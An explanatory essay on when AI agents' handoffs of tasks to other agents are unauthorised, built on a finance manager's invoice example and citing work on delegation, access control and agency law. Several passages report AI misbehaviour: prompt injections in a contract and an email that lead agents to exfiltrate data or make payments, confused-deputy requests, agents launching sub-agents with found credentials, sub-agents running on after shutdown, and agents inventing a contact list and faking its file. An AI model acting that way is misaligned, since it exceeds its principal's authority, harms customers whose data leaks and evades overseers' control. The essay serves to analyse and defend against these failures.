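# Unauthorised redelegation by AI agents: what it is, how to scope the authority to redelegate, and when the question does not arise

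## How a task passes from a person to a chain of agents

An AI agent that holds a task can hand all or part of it to a second agent, which can hand part of it to a third. Each handoff is a redelegation, in which an agent passes on work, and usually some authority, that it received from somebody else. A redelegation is unauthorised when no valid grant, default rule or later approval permits it. People have long had the same problem with deputies and subcontractors, but it is newer for software because until recently programs rarely chose other agents to do part of their work.

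### Agents, tools and workflows

An LLM agent is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to instructions, together with software that turns some of that text into action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step towards the goal, the software carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next step. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent under this definition.

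An agent acts through tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, defines a tool as a program that the model can call for a specific task, such as retrieving a web page. The model writes a message naming the tool, the program runs, and its output joins the conversation. Under the *Model Spec*, that output has no authority of its own. If a retrieved page contains the words "forward this file", the model should ignore them unless someone with authority has told it to follow such text. An ordinary tool does one thing on request, and the agent keeps the task.

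Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents. Both use language models and tools, but a workflow follows predefined code paths, while an agent's model directs its own process and tool use. One of Anthropic's examples of a workflow is writing marketing copy and then translating it. An agent could take the same two steps and produce the same text, but its model would select the second step in the middle of the job, perhaps with nobody watching. The workflow's programmer chose that step before anything ran and could have asked for permission then. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Anthropic classes as a workflow one pattern in which a central model splits up a task as it goes and hands the pieces to worker models.

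### Forty overdue invoices

Mara, a finance manager, instructs agent A to read 40 overdue invoices, send reminders to the customers and spend up to €200 on services. She gives A until 17:00. A hands the drafting of the reminders to agent B, and B hands the translation to agent C, which another company runs. Mara does not mention B, C or any other agent in her instruction.

Mara is the principal, the person or organisation from whom the chain's authority originally comes. Her own authority comes from her employer, but for these three agents it starts with her. Some researchers use the word "principal" differently. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety failures when one model instructs another, the "principal agent" is the AI system that hands work down, which here would be A. Mara gave A a grant, which is the instruction, contract, policy or credential that states what an agent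 may do and may pass on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access to data, distinguishes full grants, under which the agent acts without constraints; scoped grants, which cover a subset of the giver's powers; and conditional grants, which hold only in certain circumstances. Mara's grant is scoped by the 40 invoices and the €200 limit, and conditional on the time.

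At the first handoff, A receives the whole task, the invoices with the customers' names and debts, and the credentials (passwords or keys) needed to open the mailbox and pay for services. Only part of the responsibility passes to A. It now has the job of getting the reminders right, but nobody can dismiss a program or usefully sue it, and Reid and colleagues define the principal as the party to whom the agent's actions are ultimately attributed. If a reminder goes to a customer who paid last week, the customer will complain to Mara's company.

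To write the letters, B needs names, amounts and due dates, but not access to the mailbox or the money. If the system runs B under A's login, though, B can also send mail and spend money. The limits on the task can also get lost when A passes it on. *Delegated Misalignment* describes what an agent can do with a task it receives: keep it, refuse it, forward it unchanged, or forward it with parts cut or reworded. In the study's set-up, the receiving agent sees only the forwarded text, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. B would therefore not know about the 17:00 deadline unless A included it in the message.

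C needs only the text of the letters and the target language, but the letters show who owes how much, and that information is now on another company's machines. Reid and colleagues list such transfers among the risks of crossing an organisational boundary, because the organisation the data came from cannot undo them alone. If C's operator charges a fee, the only money available to pay it is the €200 that Mara entrusted to A. C has no dealings with Mara. It gets its instructions from B, which got its own from A.

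The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from Mara to the agent that finally acts. Nobody drew it up beforehand. *Overlaying Governance* contrasts such chains with legal contracts on this point. It describes the chains as products of the running system and says that software must evaluate them repeatedly to determine whether an agent may take the next action.

So what has Mara done in giving A the job, beyond splitting up some work? Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework paper from Google DeepMind, argue that delegation is more than cutting a task into pieces, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and so makes someone accountable for the outcome. They define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes:

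- a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability
- clear roles and boundaries, and clarity of intent
- mechanisms for establishing trust between the parties

This describes delegation done well. A would still have delegated if it had sent B only the words "write 40 reminders". "Transfer" is also a little too strong here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents receive and use access rights, notes that classical models of delegation distinguish granting authority from transferring it. Mara grants authority, because she can still write to her customers herself.

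### Able, permitted, authorised

Much confusion about agents comes from treating capability, permission and authorisation as one thing. Capability is what an agent could do if nothing stopped it. A can write a polite reminder, and very likely also a threat of legal action or an offer of half off. Permission is what the software lets the agent do. If A has an ordinary company mailbox, the mail server will deliver its messages to any address on any subject. Authorisation is what the principal has allowed, and Mara allowed reminders about 40 invoices. An email from A offering a discount would be within its capability and permissions but outside its authorisation. Conversely, Mara authorised A to spend €200, but A can't use that authority if nobody connected it to a means of payment.

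Payments are the clearest example of this gap. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI agents need verifiable delegation, discuss an agent buying a flight. The user could paste the card details into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to the budget, but the agent would then be sure to stay within budget only if the model behaved reliably and no attacker tricked it. They prefer to have the booking service store the card securely and enforce an explicit spending limit. If Mara had instead pasted in the details of a company card with a €5,000 limit, a €900 payment would go through even though she had allowed only €200.

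The terms are easy to confuse because security engineers often use "authorisation" for what the software permits. South and colleagues define it as determining which actions and resources are open to an identity that a system has already confirmed, which is close to the sense of "permission" used above. In a well-built system, the software permits exactly what the principal authorised, but the two can diverge gradually along a chain of agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authority drift" for cases in which the effective permission at the final tool has become broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the authority somebody granted at the start. An agent with a genuine identity can contribute to this drift, because confirming its identity does not narrow its permissions.

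### Doing a task and passing it on

Suppose Mara's software lets A do exactly what she wants, which is to send reminders about these invoices and nothing else. That would not settle whether A may bring in B, because the right to perform a task is separate from the right to pass it on, called redelegation authority. Few homeowners, for example, would think that giving a house-sitter a key allows the house-sitter to lend it to a friend.

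The separation predates AI. The classical models in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treat who can delegate, what they can delegate and how long the chain of delegation can be separately. Tomašev and colleagues give a reason to keep them separate for agents. An agent may be competent at its task and hold every permission the task requires, yet know too little to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. For example, A may be excellent at matching invoices to customers but poor at choosing a translation company that will handle debtors' names with care. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which are rules about which permissions an agent in the chain may grant to the next one, and an outside verifier to approve the handoff when the agent can't judge well enough itself.

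Passing work on is sometimes what an agent has been asked to do. Tomašev and colleagues contrast narrow assignments, which an agent executes to a strict specification, with open-ended ones, which give it authority to break up an objective and pursue the parts. An agent's task may even be to find others and assign work to them, which they call "delegating the act of delegation itself". Such an agent need not have the power to do the work. In an example from an O'Reilly article by the developer of one proposed technical remedy, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it. Only the banking agent needs power over the account. The bookkeeping agent needs to know that the request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent needs to know that it came from an authorised bookkeeper.

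### The usual forms of handoff

Most often, an agent passes on part of its task by starting a helper. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or engages to do part of its task, and a freshly started one commonly lasts only as long as its piece of the work. Coding agents routinely start workers to handle parts of a programming job in parallel. A worker may run on the same model from the same specification, but Reid and colleagues count each running instance as a separate agent because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. For the question of authority, the helper matters as a second agent that has received an instruction and possibly access credentials, not as an extension of A's own thinking.

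A can also call a peer, an agent that already exists and is not under A's control. B might be a drafting assistant that Mara's marketing department keeps running all year, with its own permissions and its own people in charge. The example works with either kind of B, but a peer may have access to things that A does not, so A can use it to get things done that A could not do itself. Being able to contact a peer does not mean that A's requests to it are authorised. SAGA, one of the systems that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow.

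C belongs to another organisation, so Mara's company does not have the control over it that it has over A and B. A contract or a platform's terms may govern the link, as Reid and colleagues point out, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance at all. Visibility also decreases. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the first agent in a chain may have no agreement with the third, and that the second may prefer not to reveal its supplier. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. A would then rely on B's ability to supervise, which somebody would have to certify.

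### Why this became practical in 2025 and 2026

Agents became able to carry out longer tasks at about the same time as common ways of connecting them appeared. Reid and colleagues date the rapid rise in agents' abilities, especially in software engineering, from late 2024. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gave models a standard way to reach tools and data, and Google's A2A gave agents a standard way to communicate with each other. The O'Reilly article argues that firms are solving the problem of connection faster than the problem of authority. The familiar arrangement, in which a person clicks "Allow" and one program receives limited access, does not cover agent A passing a subtask to agent B, which then starts agent C. Each further step either reuses the first credential, which is too broad, or carries none, which leaves no record. The article's writer is promoting a remedy, but the academic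 papers address the same gap.

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that designers of current multi-agent systems have mostly fixed in advance which tasks each component passes to which other. They expect agents to find and hire one another across the web, in markets where agents bid for tasks, and they argue that fixed rules will fail there. They are particularly worried about long chains, because present models comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a system instruction. A small misunderstanding, or a harm visible only in context, can therefore pass from agent A to B to C, with each acting as "an unthinking router".

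South and colleagues argue that when an agent approaches a digital service, another agent or a person, that party must be able to verify who delegated authority to the agent and exactly how far the authority extends. They define authenticated delegation as a way for third parties to confirm that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific actions. Instructions in a prompt cannot provide this confirmation, because they can fail and the other party never sees them. Restrictions that an agent's operator applies without telling the service cannot provide it either. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs into a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full abilities and opens every record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent then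 returns a diagnosis that does not take the video into account.

South and colleagues also give a legal reason for verifiable grants of authority. A principal can be bound by what a reasonable outsider takes an agent to be authorised to do, even without an explicit grant, and they doubt that this doctrine fits autonomous software neatly. They cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible. With verifiable grants, less would depend on what an agent appears to be authorised to do. They acknowledge that their proposal adds friction, that it could entrench the large identity providers, and that the translation of everyday language into access rules may go wrong, but they argue that an imperfect system would still improve on present practice.

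Chains like Mara's are less common than the literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including marketplaces, insurers and suppliers of agents, and found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding agents that start their own workers, and the firms had yet to connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. A's handoff to B is thus already ordinary in coding, while B's handoff to C is somewhat ahead of general practice and also harder to check. South and colleagues' definition concerns an agent acting for a human user, and would let B confirm that A acts for Mara. C's operator, receiving a batch of debtors' letters from B, would also need to know whether A had any right to involve B, and whether B had any right to involve C.

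## When passing a task on counts as unauthorised

No standards body is known to have settled when one agent's handoff to another is unauthorised. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, study dataspaces, which are networks where companies share data under machine-readable contracts. They report that a position paper in their field found no agreed specification for delegation by agents at organisational scale. The test below is therefore a synthesis. Its parts come from agency law (the law on people who act for others), from access-control theory (the study of how computer systems decide who may do what) and from recent papers on agent security. It consists of three questions, in this order:

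1. Did the agent hold authority that somebody had delegated to it?
2. Did it hand part of its task or authority to a distinct agent?
3. Did a grant, a default rule or an approval in force at that moment permit this handoff, to this recipient, for this purpose?

The test applies only if the agent held delegated authority and handed something to a distinct agent. Otherwise, the agent neither passes nor fails. If the test applies and nothing permitted the handoff, the handoff was unauthorised. If the records or the grant don't settle the answer, the verdict is "undetermined".

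### Where the questions come from

The question about delegated authority is based on *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body that works on digital-identity standards. Its premise is that an automated system creates no authority of its own and can exercise only what it received from a principal who either held the right or had received it from someone else.

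The question about a distinct agent has a legal and a technical source. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes the definition of a subagent in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law. A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The agent answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of delegated AI systems, adds that a further agent may receive a narrowed "submandate", whereas a tool receives an operation to perform and no mandate of its own.

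The question of whether an agent had permission to pass a task on draws on agency law and access-control theory. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under the Restatement, an agent can appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The paper adds that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so the rule does not govern it directly. But the reason for the rule may apply with greater force, because an AI agent can create sub-agents at machine speed and in numbers that no principal could review. Access-control theory contributes the idea that the right to delegate is a separate permission. In *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* (2010), for example, a user called John has a permission to delegate the updating of his student's notes, and that permission has its own conditions.

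The words "this recipient" and "in force at that moment" come from Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a companion DIF draft. Bucci wants limits on who may receive redelegated authority, with what scope and for how long. Bucci also wants systems to check authority both when a credential is issued and when an agent acts. The reference to purpose comes from *DelegateGuard*, by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), who built a program that checks each data-moving action an agent proposes before it takes effect. Every grant in their system has a purpose, and any action or further grant must fall within that purpose.

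### Kinds of breach

Mara's instruction did not mention other agents, so whether A may bring in B depends on the default rule for such instructions, which a later section covers. The variants below add to her instruction.

**No right to redelegate.** Mara writes, "Do this yourself and don't involve other agents." A gives the drafting to B anyway and is in breach from that moment, whatever B writes. Bucci calls a recipient like B a "shadow delegate". B holds no more authority than A did, so checking the amount of authority would not reveal the breach. The log would show an authorised agent at work but might not show B.

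**Wrong recipient.** Mara allows A to use the drafting assistant that her marketing department runs, but A picks a free web service instead. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the rule on subagents protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. A has replaced Mara's choice with its own. Software can easily miss this. In DelegateGuard, only the holder named in a grant can use it, but the conditions for creating a further grant restrict purpose, data, operations, destinations and depth, not who the new holder may be.

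**Depth exceeded.** Mara lets A bring in a helper but allows that helper no helpers of its own. A may therefore hand the drafting to B, but B may not hand the translation to C. If A left the limit out of its message, B could not have known about it and A made a mistake too, but Mara still had not permitted the handoff to C. A depth limit does not restrict how many helpers A can use. Forty drafting agents, one for each invoice, would all be one step below A. *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* includes a separate limit on the number of recipients to whom a person can delegate the same right at any given time.

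**Passing a task on is unauthorised if the agent's own grant has expired or been revoked.** For example, A's authority ends at 17:00, and A hands B the last five letters at 17:05. Or Mara cancels the job at 15:00, and A hands over the drafting at 15:30. Tran-Truong and colleagues note that many agent frameworks queue their work, so a worker may wake after somebody has cancelled the task. In their design, revoking a grant also revokes every grant that descends from it.

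The end of an agent's authority is harder to notice when the task is finished but the credentials still work. Suppose A sends the fortieth and last reminder at 14:30 and then asks B to draft a second round. Bucci calls this "ghost execution", in which the credential is valid and the policy check passes but the purpose is over. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on letting software act inside a user's online accounts, similarly holds that delegation is valid only while the account holder continues to authorise it.

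Timing can also leave it unclear whether a handoff was authorised. Bucci and Lu point out that a principal may revoke a delegation just as an agent acts on it, and they want governance rules to state whether actions under way may finish. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, would record in each delegation the longest delay that its users will tolerate before a revocation reaches everyone. Without a term like this, it is reasonable to judge a handoff "undetermined" if A makes it one second after Mara cancels but before the message arrives.

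**A handoff is unauthorised if its purpose was not permitted**, even if the recipient, the data and the time were. Suppose Mara permits A to share the invoices with B so that B can draft reminders, but A shares them and asks B to rank the customers most likely to go bankrupt. *Delegation Rights* explains that authorisation has to be specific to a task, because otherwise permission for one workflow becomes a general licence to act inside the account. DelegateGuard nests purposes like folders, so formatting a contract summary falls within summarising the contract, but a bankruptcy ranking would not fall within sending reminders. However, the program compares labels, and Tran-Truong and colleagues do not claim that it can infer intent from free text.

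**The agent grants more authority than it holds.** Suppose agent A has a budget of €200 and tells agent B that it may spend €500. Tran-Truong and colleagues consider such a grant dangerous even before B uses it, because it creates authority outside the chain that the user approved. Several grants can also exceed A's authority together when none does alone. If A has already spent €150 and gives B and C €40 each, the grants total €80, but A has only €50 left. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires the combined budgets of concurrent sub-agents to stay within what their parent has left. If the job needs more, the system should obtain a new grant from an independent authority "rather than pretending the parent delegated it".

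Mara's limit does not apply to money that B has from another source. Bucci allows a delegate to combine what it received with permissions it holds independently. If the marketing department gave B a translation budget of €1,000, B could pay C €300 from it, provided marketing's rules allow the expense.

The sources disagree on whether an agent may pass on all the authority it has. Bucci permits this, but Tomašev and colleagues say that a sub-delegating agent must restrict the recipient to the resources the subtask requires. Giving B full use of the mailbox to draft letters would be careless on either view, but under the test it is a breach only if Mara's grant or a default rule requires A to pass on less.

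### Why narrowing is not permission

A handoff can be unauthorised even if the recipient gets less authority than the agent passing on the task. Engineers have a well-developed remedy for agents that pass on too much authority, called attenuation, which ensures that a grant contains no more authority than the one it came from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes cryptographic attenuation as preventing further delegation from expanding the granted permissions.

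Narrowing the authority passed on does not make a redelegation authorised. Suppose Mara told A not to involve other agents, and A gives B one invoice, with no access to the mailbox or to money. A has narrowed the authority about as far as it can and has still disobeyed her. Attenuation limits how much authority an agent can pass on, but the agent needs redelegation authority to pass on any at all. DelegateGuard treats the two separately, refusing any further grant, however small, from a holder whose depth is zero.

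Lee and Lee argue that in a dataspace, the owner of the data must have a say in whether the other party may hand it to a sub-agent. They object to following capability systems here, because in those systems a token carries the right to act, and its holder can, by design, reduce the token's rights and pass it on freely. They also criticise a proposal under which sub-agents inherit their parent's constraints, because it does not specify who authorises the delegation.

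The paper's example is a certificate of origin, a trade document. For customs clearance, the main agent may read its public facts, such as the tariff code and country of origin, and its commercial quantities, such as weight and declared value. The owner sets a lower ceiling for any sub-agent, allowing only public facts, one handoff and the same purpose. A sub-agent may therefore check the tariff code, but one that needed only the declared value would exceed the ceiling, even though the main agent can read that value and the sub-agent would have far less access than the main agent.

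Only the holder knows how it will divide its work, which is a reason to leave the decision to the holder, but Lee and Lee reply that an owner can set outer limits without knowing this. Bucci makes a more practical point, that a complete ban on redelegation also fails because agents that cannot pass on a narrow permission end up sharing credentials, which give the recipient far more access. This is a good reason for Mara to let A redelegate, but A still has no right to do so when she has refused. Lee and Lee's ceiling is also a design they have not evaluated, and they concede that it does not confine information. The main agent could read the declared value and paste it into the sub-agent's instructions.

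### Authorised handoffs that go wrong later

Suppose instead that Mara approves of B, and A sends it exactly the names, amounts and dates it needs. B then writes letters that threaten court action. The handoff was authorised, and the letters are a separate failure. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses the term "agency loss" for an agent's departure from what it was authorised or expected to do, whether in its goal, its use of authority, its respect for constraints or the way it carries out the task over time. The threatening letters don't show that A had no right to involve B.

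One event can produce both sorts of failure. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a worker. An attacker has planted an instruction in the contract to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address first. If the worker sends them, it misuses data received through a legitimate handoff. If it creates a helper with wider tool access than its own, it also redelegates without authorisation.

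Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on what such controls can prevent. Their program checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, on which class of data and towards which destination, but it does not check the content or quantity. Suppose B may email debt details to Mara's customers, and it puts one customer's debts into a letter to another. If the grant treats all 40 customers as permitted destinations for the same class of data, the program cannot distinguish this letter from a proper reminder. The proof covers any monitor that ignores content and quantity. No such monitor can prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders, so a person or another program has to inspect the letters.

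### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a privileged program that another party tricks into using its privileges for them. Reid and colleagues describe the version that occurs between agents. An agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Suppose agent A is not allowed to issue credit notes, but agent F, in the finance department, is. A asks F to credit a customer €300, and F does.

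This resembles redelegation, because one agent has given another something to do, but F's authority comes from the finance department, not from A, which had no authority over credit notes to give. When A properly hands drafting to B, B works under authority that came from Mara through A. Narrowing A's grant would therefore not have stopped F. Reid and colleagues recommend narrow, task-specific permissions, but also a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action, because an upstream request is not proof of authorisation. They consider LLM agents particularly susceptible, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

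The two problems can occur together. Reid and colleagues mention a variant in which an agent configures and launches a new agent to do something the first agent isn't allowed to do itself. If agent A launches agent B and gives it a finance login that A found in a shared folder, A has passed on authority it never had.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes another mixed case, similar to Mara's. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit on its own task, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm which program called it but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. The finance sub-agent is a confused deputy. The handoff also fails the test, because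 a grant to summarise invoices does not permit an agent to assign a payment.

### Redelegation among the failures of delegated authority

Bucci's draft sorts failures of delegated authority into five categories. Unauthorised redelegation can arise under several of them, so it is not a category of its own. The examples below from Mara's case are not from the draft.

| Authority not properly… | What goes wrong | An example with Mara's agents |
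|---|---|---|
| bounded | The grant is too wide, or its limits do not carry down the chain | A's credentials allow any number of handoffs, and C brings in four more agents |
| attested | No verifiable record connects the action to the authorisation | The letters went out in French, and nobody can establish who translated them |
| enforced | A limit exists, but nothing applies it when the agent acts | Mara barred other agents, and the software let A start B |
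| authenticated | The system mistakes who is acting, or treats proof of identity as proof of authority | An impostor answers in B's name and receives the invoices |
| interpreted | The agent carries out a valid instruction in a way the principal did not mean | Mara wanted each customer's own language, and C translates everything into English |

Bucci lists "redelegation without constraint" under bounding, and the shadow delegate, the confused deputy and ghost execution under enforcement. A bounding failure calls for a better grant or narrower credentials, while an enforcement failure calls for fixing the software that did not apply an existing limit. Poor attestation usually leads to the verdict "undetermined", because nobody can reconstruct the chain. Most failures of interpretation do not involve redelegation, but Bucci notes that intent is conveyed less accurately with each handoff. B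 might take "get the letters translated" as permission to engage C when A meant B to do the translation itself.

The draft's central claim is that delegated authority fails when an agent acts, not when the authority is issued. This fits an expired grant better than a forbidden handoff. When Mara has barred other agents, A lacks the right to pass the task on from the start, so the result would be the same whether it was checked at nine in the morning or two in the afternoon. The draft also lists possible failures but does not measure how often each occurs.

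### Intent, approval, harm and the recipient

Whether A meant to break the rule doesn't affect whether passing the task on was unauthorised. Mara loses her choice of helper whether A disregarded her instruction, misread it or followed a sentence somebody planted in a customer's email. A test of intent would also be hard to apply. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) observes that traditional notions of intent and consent fit current autonomous systems poorly. People's intentions do matter for blame, because a vendor that designs A to hire the vendor's own paid services has done something worse than a vendor whose software has a bug.

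Mara's intentions matter too, because her words determine what A may do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement for the point that how much specific instruction a principal gives affects how broad the agent's implied authority is. A principal who leaves a great deal to the agent's discretion is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts, even if she regrets giving it that discretion. If Mara had written "get these out however you think best", she would have a weaker complaint about B.

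Suppose A hands the drafting to B at 14:00 against Mara's instructions, and Mara finds out at 16:00 and approves. Agency law calls this ratification. A principal who knows the material facts can adopt an act she did not authorise, and the law then treats it much as if she had authorised it beforehand. The handoff was still unauthorised when A made it, but her approval cures the breach between her and the people who run A. If Mara praises the letters without having heard of C, she has not approved C's involvement. Even when she does approve it, that doesn't remove the data from C's machines or waive a customer's contractual right not to have data shared with outside firms.

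It is unsettled how far ratification applies to programs that are not legal agents, and the technical designs make little use of it. DelegateGuard requires every grant in the chain to be active when the action takes place, so a grant that Mara issues at 16:00 would cover only later actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise puts consent in a written instrument made before any sub-agent exists. Software has to allow or refuse a handoff immediately, so it cannot rely on an approval that may never come.

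A harmless result doesn't excuse the breach. Bucci and Lu separate performance from authority, noting that a system may do a task accurately without authority or do damage while acting within it. Even if B's letters are excellent and every customer pays, A has still given debtors' names to an agent that Mara excluded. It is also hard to know that a result was harmless. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* warns that success at a local task may damage trust, privacy or the user's broader purpose. A leak from B's operator might come to light a year later. It is fair to say that a company should not hold an inquiry into every unauthorised helper, and Mara's company may sensibly do nothing, but that choice of response does not make the handoff authorised.

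B is a program, so any fault in accepting the work lies with the people who run it, and if A started B there may be no separate operator to blame. If B belongs to another firm, what that firm knew matters under agency law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if an agent discloses its principal and has authority to make the contract, the contract is between the principal and the third party. If the agent doesn't disclose its principal, the third party can treat the agent as the principal, but that is of little use when the agent is software with no assets. Under the rule of apparent authority, Mara's company may have to pay B's bill even though A broke Mara's instructions, if the company led B's operator reasonably to believe that A could engage helpers.

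B's operator is easier to blame if it had a way to check A's authority. It would have little excuse for ignoring an automatic check like the one *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes. Without such a check, B has only A's word. Bucci and Lu's default is to refuse any action that a system cannot positively determine to be authorised, although they add that refusal also has consequences and should follow rules set in advance. Applied strictly, their default could make B refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

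If A had no right to involve B, then B has no authority from Mara to pass on to C, even if B is blameless and chose C carefully. Tran-Truong and colleagues' safety condition requires an unbroken chain of active grants leading back to the user, and B never received a valid grant.

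## When the test does not apply

Some events look like redelegation but don't meet a condition the test requires. If agent A uses a currency converter, it hasn't handed work to another agent, so nobody needs to ask whether Mara allowed A to appoint the converter. The verdict is "not applicable" rather than "pass", because passing means that an agent handed work to another agent with permission. A may still have done something else wrong, such as converting the wrong amount.

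A run is one job, from Mara's instruction to the end of A's work. It can therefore get one of four verdicts: not applicable, authorised, unauthorised or undetermined. A run is undetermined if the question of permission arises but the records or the grant leave it open.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, which proposes a method for testing agents that act for people and companies. Their software rates every mandatory check on an action as pass, fail or unknown. An irrelevant check doesn't pass automatically; somebody has to declare that it lies outside the set of checks for that kind of action. This makes it harder to invent an exemption after seeing the result. They have not tested the method empirically, but this rule is bookkeeping and hardly needs a trial. The six exemptions below are a synthesis, like the test itself.

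### When the first agent has nothing to hand over

An agent acting without delegated authority has none to redelegate. Suppose an intruder's program gets into Mara's mailbox and starts a second program to copy the invoices. Neither program ever had authority from Mara. Her company is dealing with a break-in, so the question of whether the first program was entitled to redelegate does not arise.

An agent whose principal has disappeared is a borderline case. Reid and colleagues mention agents that operate without an accountable principal, either because they were set up to act on their own behalf or because they outlived the person they worked for. They leave the legal consequences to lawyers. An agent that never had a principal is close to "not applicable". But if Mara leaves the company and A goes on engaging B every month because nobody switched it off, the test applies, because A once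 held delegated authority. If that authority has lapsed, the lapse counts against the handoff.

Reid and colleagues also use a confusingly similar term, "unauthorised sub-agent instances", for sub-agents that keep running after somebody terminates the agent that started them. If Mara permits A to start B, and B keeps drafting after an administrator stops A at 15:00, the shutdown has failed, but the handoff from A to B is still authorised. If B then engages C at 15:20, the test applies to that new handoff.

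The test also doesn't apply to an agent that cannot reach or start another agent. If A has only the invoice table and a program that fills in a fixed reminder template, it has no way to give anybody work. Reid and colleagues treat delegation between agents as a risk factor, a condition that makes failure likelier without being a failure itself. In their account, the risk is in play whenever two things are true:

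- the system's architecture lets agents issue work to peers or sub-agents
- nothing verifies the authority again with the principal at each step

The architecture condition fits the exemption well because it concerns what the system makes possible, not what the agent usually does. The verification condition is useful for judging risk but not for deciding whether the test applies. A system that rechecks every handoff is safer, but each handoff still either has permission or lacks it, and the recheck is one way to find out. Good controls therefore don't qualify a company for the exemption.

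A shared folder makes this exemption less clear. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including files that both can read and write. If B, the marketing department's drafting agent, writes a letter from any file saved in a shared folder, then A hands over work by saving the invoices there, even though A can't send B a message.

Influence through a shared file is not enough to make a handoff, though. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. The original request to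 look it up might count as a handoff, but creating the file did not assign work to the agents that found it later.

### When the recipient receives no delegated work

**Ordinary tools and subroutines** have no delegated discretion to misuse. Tomašev and colleagues normally assume that a delegated task is too complex for a system subroutine, though they add that outsourcing simpler tasks to a subroutine still requires care. Adding VAT to an invoice is simple enough for a subroutine, and a program that does it lacks the loop that Reid and colleagues use to define an agent.

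A model that only translates a single letter from English into French is a less clear case. Tomašev and colleagues say that an advanced agent could delegate a task to a specialist model "without any notable agency", so their use of "delegate" covers it. But the test requires a distinct agent, and a model that can't choose its next step isn't one. The verdict is therefore "not applicable", though sending debtors' names to the model's operator may still break a data rule.

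The loop is an imperfect criterion. Reid and colleagues note that chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops, and a program that resends a bounced email three times arguably has one. It seems sensible to also ask whether the recipient can choose among steps that the principal would care about.

A small task doesn't turn its recipient into a tool. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can bypass their delegation protocols and be executed directly, because negotiation and verification would take more effort than the task justifies. Their reason for this exception is efficiency, so a handoff that Mara has forbidden stays unauthorised, even for a single three-line letter.

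**Agents that the principal appointed directly** get their authority from her, so the first agent has not passed any on to them. Mara might tell B to draft the letters and tell A to send whatever B writes. When A gives B the due dates, it is cooperating with another agent Mara chose.

It is harder to say who appointed the second agent in some customer-service systems. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which a router agent passes a query, with its full context, to a specialist agent. If the company has fixed in advance that every refund query goes to the refund agent, the company appointed that agent and the router only forwards the query. A router that selects a specialist and writes its instructions is closer to redelegating with permission, so "authorised" fits better. "Authorised" also fits better if Mara writes "use B if you need help" to A, since A then decides whether to bring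 B in. Nobody has done anything wrong in these examples, but the choice of verdict affects any count of handoffs.

**Recipients that only answer a question** fall outside the test if they receive no task, no authority and no restricted data. For example, A might ask a public information agent for the statutory interest rate on late payments in Germany. The information agent learns nothing about Mara's customers and has nothing to do after it answers.

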